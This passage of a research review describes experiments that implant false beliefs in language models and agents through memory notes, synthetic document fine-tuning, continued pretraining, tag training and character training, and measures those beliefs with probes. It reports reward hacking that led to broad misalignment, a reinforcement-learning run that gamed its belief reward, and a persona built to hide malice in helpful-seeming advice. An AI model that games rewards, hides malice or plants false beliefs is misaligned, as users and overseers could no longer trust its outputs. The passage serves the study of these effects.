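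Xiong and colleagues also found that agents can safely lose many of their records. They added a second rule that deletes records the agent has rarely used. With the correct answers as a check, the two rules left the health-records agent with 248 records instead of 1,012, and its accuracy was 42.9%.

Preventing a bad note may be easier than finding it later. Nakayashiki added three sentences to the instructions for writing lessons, asking the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew at the time. This reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. A different set of instructions, used after both successes and failures, let the model say that nothing needed to change and reduced the figure to 3.1%. Ordinary instructions ask for a lesson after every failure, so they may lead a model to find one where there is none. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much. It chose the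 worse tool in 16.9% of cases originally, 18.4% with the first change and 15.2% with the second.

### Notes that carry probabilities

Liao and colleagues tried to fix the note itself. Their agent stores several explanations for the timeouts, each with a probability, instead of only "API X failed". It sees all of them when it retrieves the note and can then try the service again.

A language model estimates how strongly each new observation supports an explanation, as a number Δ between 0 and 1. The software then raises the explanation's probability from *p* to

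*p′* = min[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99]

For example, if the agent gives a temporary limit a probability of 0.7 and then makes an observation with Δ = 0.5, the new probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A cap of 0.99 keeps the agent from becoming certain. If an observation supports a rival explanation, the software lowers the probability to 0.25 and keeps the old value as history.

In household tasks, the agent succeeded 59.9% of the time with this memory and 28.7% with a version that stored single conclusions. When the agent kept the probabilities but could not use them on retrieval, it succeeded 51.8% of the time. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the memory stores and updates claims rather than from showing the model the probabilities. When the researchers planted false notes, the agent corrected them at nearly twice the rate of an agent with ordinary notes, and took 4.75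 steps on average.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are confidence scores rather than true probabilities. New explanations start between 0.7 and 0.9, so two contradictory explanations can both start above 0.5. The formula also treats every observation as independent evidence. If an agent recorded a single timeout three times, each with a strength of 0.7, its confidence that the service is broken would rise from 0.70 to 0.91 and then to 0.97. A memory like this can correct a false note when the agent makes new observations, but it could strengthen the note if the agent mistakes its own earlier conclusions for observations.

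### Whether a note can be an agent's belief

An agent includes a model, stored notes and the software that retrieves them. Together, the notes and software can carry a claim from one session to the next, even though a note leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Philosophers have debated a similar case in people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go. They argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Their argument depends on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily, and trusting it without checking.

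By the same standard, some of an agent's notes are operative beliefs. Suppose an agent retrieves the note "API X failed" whenever a job could use that service, and avoids the service without testing it. The claim determines what the agent does, even though nobody has asked it whether API X works. The lessons from bad luck come close to this. When a lesson changed the model's choice of tool, the model acted on the lesson even though better evidence was available.

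Many notes do not meet this standard. Software that searches for similar tasks may fail to find a note when it matters. A model may also read a note and not act on it. In Nakayashiki's experiment, 67% of the lessons that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after a chance failure named the worse tool, but the model never chose that tool. In one of these lessons, it described a single failure as "expected variance".

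One objection is that an agent may follow a note without believing it, as a person may follow a manual. If a machine doesn't respond as the manual describes, a person who is only following the manual will doubt it, while a person who believes it will look for the fault elsewhere. The same test works for agents. An agent that tries API X again after a few weeks is treating its note as a report that may be out of date. The agent that saw an empty pot several times and kept recording a substance in it was treating its summary as fact, or at least failing to check it.

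Deleting the note is a less decisive test for an agent than for a model. A model goes back to its usual answers when the text is gone. An agent may still have records of tasks it carried out under the note's influence, and it could write the same rule again from those. The claim would then survive the deletion even though no weights had changed, and removing it would require finding and deleting those records too.

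Giving the same notes to a different model would show whether such a belief depends on the model reading them. If the new model also avoided API X, the belief would be stored in the agent's notes rather than in either model. If it ignored the notes, the belief would depend on how the first model read them. Nakayashiki's large differences between models suggest that the choice of model matters, but each model read only lessons it had written itself, so the differences could come from the writing as much as from the reading.

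## Fine-tuning on thousands of documents that assert a falsehood

A false claim in an agent's notes can return session after session, but only while the note exists. Training can put the claim into the model's weights, where it affects every conversation. The most thorough experiments use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many model-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Usually, one model writes the documents and another is trained on them. Slocum and colleagues, for example, had Anthropic's Claude models write the documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. The results therefore show what repeated text in training can do, but not whether a model's own text would have a stronger effect.

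### Writing 40,000 documents about one claim

Slocum and colleagues began with a description, up to several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In the description for the cake claim, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450 °F and also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. The description includes reasons and consequences, which make the claim easier to believe and answer questions that a single sentence would leave open.

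A language model then turned the description into documents:

1. It listed kinds of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
2. For each kind, it came up with ideas for particular documents.
3. It wrote each document in full.
4. It criticised and revised each one.

This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost about $80 per claim. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts. They also put a short tag at the start of each artificial document and left the tag out of the training objective. Without these two steps, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

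They tested 24 false claims in four classes, nearly always with one claim per model.

| Class | Example | Conflict with what the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant | Cakes bake at 450 °F | Basic knowledge contradicts it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge contradicts it |
| Before the model's knowledge ends | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the real vote contradict it, but it could have happened |
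| After the model's knowledge ends | The Assad regime crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data contradicts it |

The cake claim is in the blatant class, on which fine-tuning did worst. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training, a measure of the claim's plausibility, explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

### Using the claim in other tasks

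In the tests of use, models do tasks such as writing software for a smart oven, without being told to give the baking temperature. Fine-tuned models relied on their implanted claims in most of these tasks, though they relied less on blatantly false claims when doing a practical job. The tasks look very different from the training documents, so the models were not just continuing a familiar kind of text. One model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

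Some tasks did come close to stating the claim. One false claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at price levels based on the Fibonacci sequence. A request to improve a trading program mentioned that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. The fine-tuned model built the Fibonacci effect into the program and cited the fictitious researcher credited with discovering it.

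Slocum and colleagues compared fine-tuning with two methods that take less compute. One was prompting, for which Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that argued for the claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. Prompted models used false claims in tasks about as readily as fine-tuned models did.

The other method, AlphaEdit, changes a fact directly in the weights. It looks for a layer that stores the fact and adjusts that layer so that the activations for a subject, such as "cake baking", lead to "450 °F" instead of "350 °F". AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly every test. It needs short sentences with a clear subject and object, so the researchers had to split each description into many separate edits. The model could not connect sentences that were too short with the others. In sentences that were too long, the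 activations at the subject also carried information about the rest of the sentence, so the edit attached the new fact to that mixture. Making more edits per claim did not help.

### Why prompted claims collapse under challenge

Prompted and fine-tuned models behaved very differently when someone questioned the claim. Kansas voters rejected the amendment in 2022, but both kinds of model said at first that it had passed. When the researchers told them that their training had included something false, the fine-tuned model still said the amendment had passed 52–48, while the prompted model said that voters had defeated it. In a debate with another model, the fine-tuned model defended its answer with details about rural turnout, while the prompted model ended by calling its own account "problematic".

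A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model still has the correct fact. It uses the false one because of the prompt, and a later instruction to answer from first principles can override that prompt. Two further tests support this explanation. Models told to pretend a claim was true kept up the pretence well on direct questions, but badly when they also had to scrutinise their reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, these models often dropped the claim, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it if it was subtle or concerned a past event.

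Blatantly false claims were fragile even after fine-tuning. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly labeled it false when asked to find errors in a text. Models trained on blatantly false claims also often chose the true description when Slocum and colleagues showed them the true and false ones side by side.

The cake claim held up better than expected for a claim of its class when a model reasoned for longer. The researchers implanted it and five other claims in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and let the model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one answer, the model acknowledged that 350 °F is common advice but still settled on 450 °F. Across the six claims, longer reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through in at most about 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that current training gives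 models little reason to question what they firmly believe.

In one test, the researchers asked each fine-tuned model to find errors in an answer it had just given, and told it either that it had written the answer or that another model had. In some cases, models were moderately better at finding the falsehood when told that another model had written the answer.

Good evidence weakened the false beliefs more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned the true description, fine-tuned models gave up many of their false claims. A search that returned the false description changed the original model's answers about as much, so this is mostly evidence that models defer to documents they have just read. Even so, an agent that wrongly believes in baking at 450 °F might use the right temperature after looking up a recipe.

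### What the truth probes found

The ordinary truth probe classified most implanted claims as true and the correct answers as false, though many blatant claims were again exceptions. It did the same for prompted claims, so this result cannot explain why those collapse. But when the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probe's readings fell further for prompted claims than for fine-tuned ones. This matches the models' behaviour and suggests that the prompted claims had only temporary support.

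The stricter probe, which looks for any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, worked on prompted claims and on most fine-tuned ones. It failed on all five claims about events after the model's knowledge ends and on three of the five about earlier events. These are the best candidates for beliefs that the model represents just like ordinary knowledge. The probe had also picked up features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims partly as suppositions. (The strict test used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, to save computation.)

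### Repetition and variety

The models usually began to give false answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Training on more documents continued to strengthen the effect for blatantly false claims.

Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Paraphrases were enough to make the model give the false answer when asked directly. They did much less for tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly, and performance on those tasks improved greatly with variety. In the cake case, paraphrases alone could produce a model that answers 450 °F but doesn't reliably set the oven to that temperature. Documents about recipes, equipment and safety also train the model to use the claim.

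In another comparison, the researchers kept the amount of training the same but repeated fewer documents more often. Belief in the more plausible claims hardly changed. For one blatantly false claim, about comments in computer code, belief measured by answers to open questions fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000. A small, varied set can therefore be enough unless the claim conflicts strongly with what the model knows.

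The credibility of the documents had little effect on whether the model believed them. Replacing the people and institutions in them with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference. Adding a notice at the top of each document, saying that it was synthetic and designed to make models believe something false, weakened the model's belief only in the blatantly false claims. When asked, the model easily recognised such documents as false, but training on them still changed what it believed.

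One intervention did prevent belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt gave the false description and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. This would also fit the weak beliefs that Sturgeon and colleagues found in models trained to play historical figures.

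### False statements in continued pretraining

No document in the cake experiment argued for 350 °F, but in practice training data often contain both sides of a disputed fact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the share of texts that gave a false answer. They trained four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters using continued pretraining, in which developers update a model by training it further on plain text.

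The researchers chose 52 questions and paired each correct answer with a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. They wrote up both answers in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. They then measured the model's preference as

Δ = ln *p*(correct answer | question) − ln *p*(false answer | question)

If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Marseille 0.1, Δ is 1.79. If training reverses the two probabilities, Δ becomes −1.79, and the researchers say that the belief has flipped. (These probabilities are invented.)

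When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. The rate rose to 27 to 33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. Churina and colleagues write in their summary that "moderate" exposure of 50 to 100% flips over 55% of answers, but that holds only at the top of that range. The share of unclear answers stayed about the same, so the models were switching from the correct answer to the false one rather than becoming unsure.

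Preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training and then flipped suddenly. In the all-false condition, this happened after about 1,000 steps. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the false answer overtook the correct one mainly in the last third of the layers. Copying activations at the end of the question from the original model into the retrained one restored the correct preference in up to 57% of flipped cases. This worked less well when the retrained model preferred the false answer more strongly.

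These results are weaker evidence of belief than those of Slocum and colleagues, because the main tests are direct questions about the fact itself. Early in training, the models could defend their false answers, for instance by explaining that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into fragments and loops. Their commonsense reasoning also got much worse. The training data contained only texts about the chosen questions, whereas half of Slocum and colleagues' documents were ordinary web text, which may have protected their models from this damage.

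The documents also did not always assert a falsehood. Several texts meant to teach the models that hockey players hit a "ball", not a "puck", described street hockey, which people do play with a ball.

### Beliefs that do not control later learning

A belief might also affect what a model learns next. If a model thinks an action is harmless, training it to perform that action should not make it behave badly elsewhere. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Earlier research had found that models trained to reward hack can become broadly misaligned, and that the problem largely disappears if the training prompts say reward hacking is acceptable.

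Jose and Stastny tried to put the same message into the weights by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then endorsed this view in tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including adversarial prompts and debates. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding problems with incorrect tests until it cheated almost every time.

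Fine-tuning on the documents did not protect models against misalignment. Models fine-tuned on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without them. The original model, with the reassuring message in its prompt, scored close to models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny trained another model on about 19,000 documents which said that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. After this model learned to cheat, it judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions. The original model, which learned to cheat without training on these documents, showed no such change. They conclude that documents at this scale can add an association but do not easily override one from pretraining.

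The experiment used one model and tested a view about whether cheating is acceptable, which differs from a factual claim about oven temperatures. The documents may also have strengthened the link between cheating and bad behaviour, since the model was already somewhat more misaligned on one test before it learned to cheat. Still, the result shows that a claim can pass the behavioural tests of belief depth without affecting later training the way a real belief would be expected to.

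### A model that accepts any claim in a tag

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally needs a separate training run for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe whatever claim appears inside a tag in its prompt. They used Claude models to write about 10,000 false claims and hundreds of documents about each. They then trained Qwen3 8B to write each document after a tag containing its claim. To test the model, they put a claim it had never seen in the tag and followed it with ordinary user questions.

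The researchers counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the claim and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions about claims not used in training, the share of answers counted as belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Adding more documents about the same claims raised the share much less. With 40 training claims, it was 0.21 with one document per claim, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The model seems to have learned a general habit of treating tagged text as its own knowledge, and it needed many different claims to learn it.

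Part of the improvement is in how the model talks about its source. In the test with 40 training claims, the untrained model already relied on the tagged claim in 30% of answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. The difference is clearer in a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B. After training on 1,000 or more claims, it went along with about 90% of them, but did so without citing the source in no more than 20% of answers. These citations show that the model was still treating the claim as something it had been given, though they don't prove disbelief, because people also cite sources they trust.

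The 8B model came close to models fine-tuned on a single claim when answering questions about a claim's consequences and making rough estimates, except for events after its knowledge cutoff. On one set of facts, when a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, the 8B model kept asserting it in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the untrained model. Models fine-tuned on a single claim did so more often than the 8B model.

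However, fine-tuning a model on a single false claim can apparently make it more willing to accept other invented things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various invented minerals, rivers and companies were real. The original model gave an average probability of 0.01 that they were, compared with 0.34 for models fine-tuned on a single false claim and 0.12 for the model trained with tags.

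### Reading the model's doubts with a Jacobian lens

A model that has learned not to mention its source could still represent the claim as false. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the model into words. The model can convert only its last layer's activations directly into word probabilities, so the lens multiplies a middle layer's activations *h* by a matrix *J*, which approximates how a change in *h* would affect the last layer. The model's usual output step then turns *Jh* into a ranked list of words.

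The researchers counted how many of the top ten words were words for falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" and their Chinese equivalents. The table gives the average count at the end of the tag, just after the model has read the claim.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on one false claim | The same claim | 0.006 |
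| Fine-tuned on one false claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Trained with tags | True | 0.010 |
| Trained with tags | False | 0.013 |

The model trained with tags showed almost no sign of doubt about false claims. A lens fitted separately to the trained model gave similar results, so the original lens had not simply stopped working after training.

However, a lack of falsity words doesn't establish belief, because a model that had stopped checking whether tagged claims are true would give the same reading. There is some evidence of this, since training also reduced the count for untagged false statements in the system prompt from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The readings also did not predict which claims the tag-trained model would keep when a user pushed back.

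### Training against a measure of belief

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt. A second model read each response, including the reasoning, and gave a reward only if the response relied on the claim without mentioning where it came from. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched the rate of models fine-tuned on a single claim. On the pushback test, the share of claims the model kept rose from 47% to 55%.

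The reward was almost the same as the researchers' main measure of belief. Before this training, a model's failure to cite the prompt was some evidence that it treated the claim as its own knowledge. Afterwards, the model might only have learned not to mention the source, and the score would rise either way. Some failed runs show how easily this can happen. With one setting, the model reached a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning, which left it nowhere to mention the prompt. With an earlier version of the reward that allowed indirect references, the model relied on 95% of the claims but cited the prompt in most of those answers.

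The pushback test and the Jacobian lens are more informative here because neither was part of the reward. After reinforcement learning, the lens still showed few signs of doubt, and the model was less likely to keep a claim when the lens showed more of them. This modestly supports a real change in belief, but the model did worse on the pushback test than models fine-tuned on a single claim.

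## Fine-tuning on a model's descriptions of its own character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on text the models had written about themselves, whereas the documents about cakes and concrete came from other models and described the world. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use character training to give their chatbots a stable personality but have not published their full methods. Maiya and colleagues released the first open version.

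Training a model on a claim about its own character can make the claim true, unlike training it on a claim about aluminium. If developers train a model on its own statement that it is easy-going, it may become easy-going. Researchers then can't tell from its relaxed answers whether it believes the statement or has only picked up the manner. The mistaken beliefs of historical figures make a better test, because they stay false however the model is trained.

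### From a list of traits to 12,000 transcripts

Maiya and colleagues trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt 11 personas. These included a sarcastic one, a nonchalant one, a loving one and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in apparently helpful advice. The training had three stages:

1. The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
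2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions. The student model answered the same prompts without it. Training then made the student favour the teacher's answers over its own.
3. The student wrote 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or talked to itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on them.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation. Let *p* be the probability that the student gives to an answer and *p*₀ the probability it gave before training. The method computes

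*m* = ln(*p*/*p*₀) for the teacher's answer − ln(*p*/*p*₀) for the student's answer

and minimises −ln σ(0.1*m*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). At the start *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises *m* to 20, the loss falls to 0.13. (Maiya and colleagues added two further terms to keep training stable and help it generalise.) In this stage, the student's own text serves as the example to avoid. Only in the third stage does it become the example to follow.

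For 10,000 of the transcripts, the student answered ten prompts 1,000 times each. The prompts included requests for a Wikipedia-style biography, an account of how training had changed its values, and a diary entry for future versions of itself to remember. In its biography, the nonchalant Llama expanded its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed "eight guiding principles". The other 2,000 transcripts were ten-turn conversations between two copies of the student. In half of these, the copies could talk about anything, and in the other half they were invited to reflect on themselves.

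The student wrote its self-descriptions and conversations with the constitution in its instructions. Before training, the researchers removed the instructions from the self-descriptions and replaced those for the conversations with a note that the other speaker was a copy. The student therefore learned to write the same things without being given the constitution. Its self-descriptions restate traits that people chose and add details that the student made up, so they are not discoveries about itself.

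### Which traits the models choose

Maiya and colleagues measured a trained model's personality by the traits it chose to adopt, because asking about its personality would only show that it can repeat its training data. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the model had chosen. From 25,000 such judgements, the researchers gave each of about 150 traits an Elo score, the rating used in chess. A trait rated 200 points above another should be chosen over it about 76% of the time.

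The three models ranked the traits more similarly after training on the loving constitution, with the average correlation between their rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also became less likely to choose opposing traits, such as arrogance, although the constitutions described only the behaviour the researchers wanted.

This is good evidence that training changed the models' general manner and not just their answers to familiar prompts. But GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so it may have favoured the style it had taught. The reported scores also cover only the full training, so they don't show what the self-written stage contributed.

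### What the self-written stage adds

Two other tests compared full training with preference training alone. In one, the researchers took 500 prompts and added instructions meant to make the model drop its persona. A classifier then predicted from each response which of the 11 personas the model had. Models that had the persona only in their instructions often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Trained models stayed in character more often, and fully trained models did so most often.

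Some of the eight instructions are ambiguous. One was to drop any role-play and respond in a way that felt true to the model's "real identity". A model that is now sarcastic by default could obey this and still be sarcastic. A clearer instruction was to "Try VERY HARD to respond NEUTRALLY", and a model that stays sarcastic after that has failed to follow it.

In the other test, the untrained model wrote the first reply and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The trained model's earlier turn therefore contained bland text that didn't fit its persona. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly. The last row comes from a separate comparison and shows how often GLM 4.5 Air rated responses from full training as more coherent than those from preference training alone.

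| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1, with the self-written stage | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Full training judged more coherent | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The self-written stage clearly helped the models resist the earlier text in their context, but it is less clear why. The preference stage used single exchanges, while the self-written stage included 2,000 long conversations, so the models may just have learned to stay in character over several turns. The additional training, about 8 million tokens, may also have helped. Maiya and colleagues did not test transcripts written by another model, but they suggested that later work vary the source of the transcripts.

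The effect may also be narrow. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* reports that a persona classifier's F1 score fell to between 0.29 and 0.55 on prompts unlike the chats used in training, with large differences between personas.

A model can also acquire a character without describing itself. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wanted models to be cautious with money to a set degree. For example, the model should take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. The model wrote answers to 960 open-ended situations, and a frozen copy with a constitution in its prompt computed the probability of each word in those answers. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

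Two Gemma models came to choose the intended option about as often as their prompted copies, while two Qwen models improved much less. But when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for instance by having the model act through a software tool, the best Qwen versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained directly on worked examples. The model had written the training text itself, but about decisions rather than about its own character. A character can therefore affect what a model does even if the model has never described itself.

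### False claims that a figure would accept or reject

None of these tests measured whether a model believes what its character says. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with 15 historical personas, using two sets of 120 false claims for each. For Charles Darwin, one set contains claims he would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and the other contains claims he would have rejected, which might include that light takes no time to travel.

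Both sets are false today and cover similar topics. If playing Darwin only confused the model about truth in general, both should change equally. The researchers therefore measured

gap = (change in truth reading for accepted claims) − (change for rejected claims)

At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between the probe's readings for accepted and rejected claims was 0.86 in raw units with a persona prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning on in-character answers. These figures do not mean that Llama came to represent the aether as real. At layer 30, the persona prompt lowered the readings for every kind of statement, including plain truths. The gap arose because readings fell by only 0.91 for accepted claims but by 1.88 for rejected ones.

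Part of the gap also has nothing to do with the particular figure. When the context contained 32 first-person facts from the figure's life, the gap was 0.88. It was still 0.67 when the facts came from other figures' lives and 0.33 when they were neutral encyclopedia facts. In Qwen3 8B, only the matching facts produced a gap. (The Llama figures in this comparison are from layer 30, where the probe is unreliable on chat-formatted text, so they deserve less weight.)

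After ordinary persona fine-tuning, falsehoods that the imitated figure would have accepted scored 0.43 on the scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), while truths the figure would have accepted scored 0.86. The model could speak fluently as Darwin and still represent his mistakes as less true than his correct beliefs.

### Persona training, character training and emergent misalignment

Sturgeon and colleagues then applied Maiya and colleagues' method to the same historical figures. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data can make a model broadly malicious. After training on bad medical advice, Llama gave malicious answers to 6% of open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, compared with none before.

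| | Persona fine-tuning | Character training | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 300 in-character answers written by Claude | A teacher's answers, then the model's self-descriptions | 7,049 examples of bad medical advice |
| Claims in the truth reading | The figure's false beliefs | The figure's false beliefs | Falsehoods about historical atrocities |
| Change in truth reading | +0.05 | +0.124 | +0.28 |
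| Claims defended when challenged | 14.2% | 62.3% | 56% |
| Claims used in later reasoning | 34.5% | 70.1% | 82% |

Character training made Llama defend the figures' beliefs about as often as the misaligned model defended its falsehoods, but Llama defended only 13.5% of the claims that the figure would have rejected. The training also made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Of the methods for playing a historical figure, this one came closest to producing beliefs the model acts on.

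The three truth readings are hard to compare. The figures for persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment are changes in the scores of false claims. The +0.124 for character training is the gap between accepted and rejected claims, and it comes from layer 30 rather than layer 56.

At layer 56, the gap after character training was 0.201 with a probe retrained on the new model, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original probe's direction rescaled to fit the new model. The gap varies too much with calibration to support a precise ranking. The shift still seems real, because it was positive for all 15 personas with the retrained probe, and 61% of it remained after the researchers removed the direction that separates accepted from rejected claims.

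The reading for emergent misalignment is more secure, because the original probe gave an even larger shift. The misaligned models' behaviour is less informative, because they defended false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary factual errors, for which Llama's truth readings had barely moved (+0.01). They seem to have become more prone to defending falsehoods in general. Llama defended true statements only 35% of the time, so it had not stopped backing down altogether.

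### Why the comparison does not isolate self-written text

The largest and most secure change in the truth readings followed training on medical advice from outside the model, so what a model represents as true can shift without training on text it wrote. If text had a stronger effect because the model wrote it, character training should have produced the largest change.

It is unclear whether it helps, because the methods differ in almost everything else. Persona fine-tuning only trained the model to imitate a small set of answers. Character training used far more text and had a preference stage, in which DeepSeek V4 wrote the preferred answers. Emergent misalignment involved neither a figure nor a constitution.

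Sturgeon and colleagues ruled out one explanation, the amount of training. They fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 in-character answers as Ada Lovelace, using the same settings and number of examples as for the misaligned model trained on bad medical advice. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of its false claims, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model. But they tested only ordinary persona fine-tuning on one figure, not the self-written stage of character training. To isolate the effect of authorship, someone would have to compare training on transcripts the student wrote with training on the same number written by another model, using the same constitution and prompts.

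The character training may also have attached the beliefs only to the persona. The researchers kept the persona's prompt in place when they tested the trained models, so Llama still had instructions to be Darwin when it defended the aether. They did not report what it said about the aether without those instructions. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* shows that a model can have a claim in its weights but rely on it in only one role. After training on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain false claim, the model acted as though it believed the claim only when its prompt called it Qwen3.

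### Persona prompts and long conversations

Prompting a model to play Darwin did not move its truth readings for his false beliefs into the range of true statements, but a conversation about chakras reversed Gemma's truth readings on that topic. Both experiments put the model in a role without changing its weights, but they differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Persona prompts | Long conversations |
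|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Probe's training data | Plain true and false statements | Yes/no answers, some with an instruction to reverse them |
| What the probe reads | The end of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn |
| What counts as a change | How far a claim moves towards the average true statement | Whether the wrong answer outscores the right one |
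| Claims tested | Beliefs of the figure's era, mostly never discussed | The topic the model has just been discussing |
| Framing | Instructions to be a named historical person | A conversation in which "Gemma" speaks about itself |

Some of the difference comes from the measures. A reversal requires only that two answers swap places, whereas a claim has to move much further to count as true on Sturgeon and colleagues' scale. Persona prompts also had a clear effect on their relative measure, with accepted falsehoods rising by 0.86 relative to rejected ones.

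The position of the text seems to matter less. Sturgeon and colleagues got nearly the same results when they scored statements in the model's own turn, where they would count as the model's claims rather than the user's. They did not test yes/no answers, which may depend more on the preceding conversation. Model size is also an unlikely explanation, because Lampinen and colleagues found larger reversals in larger Gemma models, and Llama is larger than any of them.

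The choice of questions probably matters a lot. In the chakras conversation, Gemma repeatedly made claims about chakras, and the readings reversed on that topic but not for general facts. The persona prompt for Darwin described his manner and the limits of his knowledge without mentioning the aether, so the model had not just made most of the claims in that experiment. Those claims suited the role, unlike the general facts in Gemma's conversation, which may be why their readings changed at all.

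The condition with 32 facts from a figure's life also put the text in the model's own turn, but the facts were harmless details, such as where the person was born. With all 32 in place, the model took on the figure's identity about half the time, but the figure's false beliefs still did not read as true. A long stretch of text in the model's turn is evidently not enough to make claims read as true if the text doesn't assert them.

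Differences in framing support the same explanation. An instruction to be a Victorian naturalist marks what follows as a performance, as does a story about a civilisation in the Sun, which had little effect on Gemma's readings. In the conversations that caused reversals, the model spoke as itself. The two sets of results are compatible if readings change most for claims a model has just made repeatedly as itself, and least for claims that only follow from an assigned character.

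Nobody has yet varied these factors within one model. An experiment could have Llama defend the existence of the aether for ten turns, once as Darwin and once under its own name, and apply both kinds of probe to the same claims each time. Repetition would be the main cause if the readings reversed in both cases, whereas framing would be if they reversed only when Llama spoke under its own name. An engineering task that depends on whether light needs a medium, and doesn't mention Darwin, could then show whether Llama was relying on the claim.

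## Repeated fine-tuning on a model's own answers

When developers repeatedly train a model on its own answers, collecting new answers for each round, any change in one round carries over into the next. Experiments on arithmetic partly support the simple expectation that the model becomes more likely to say and do whatever it has been saying. But some models that were first trained on their own refusals of harmful requests ended up complying with most such requests.

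### Arithmetic errors that later rounds reinforce

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a very small model (14 million parameters) to add numbers written backwards, so that 85513 + 68719 = 154232 becomes 31558 + 91786 = 232451. This makes addition easier because the model can carry digits in the same direction as it writes.

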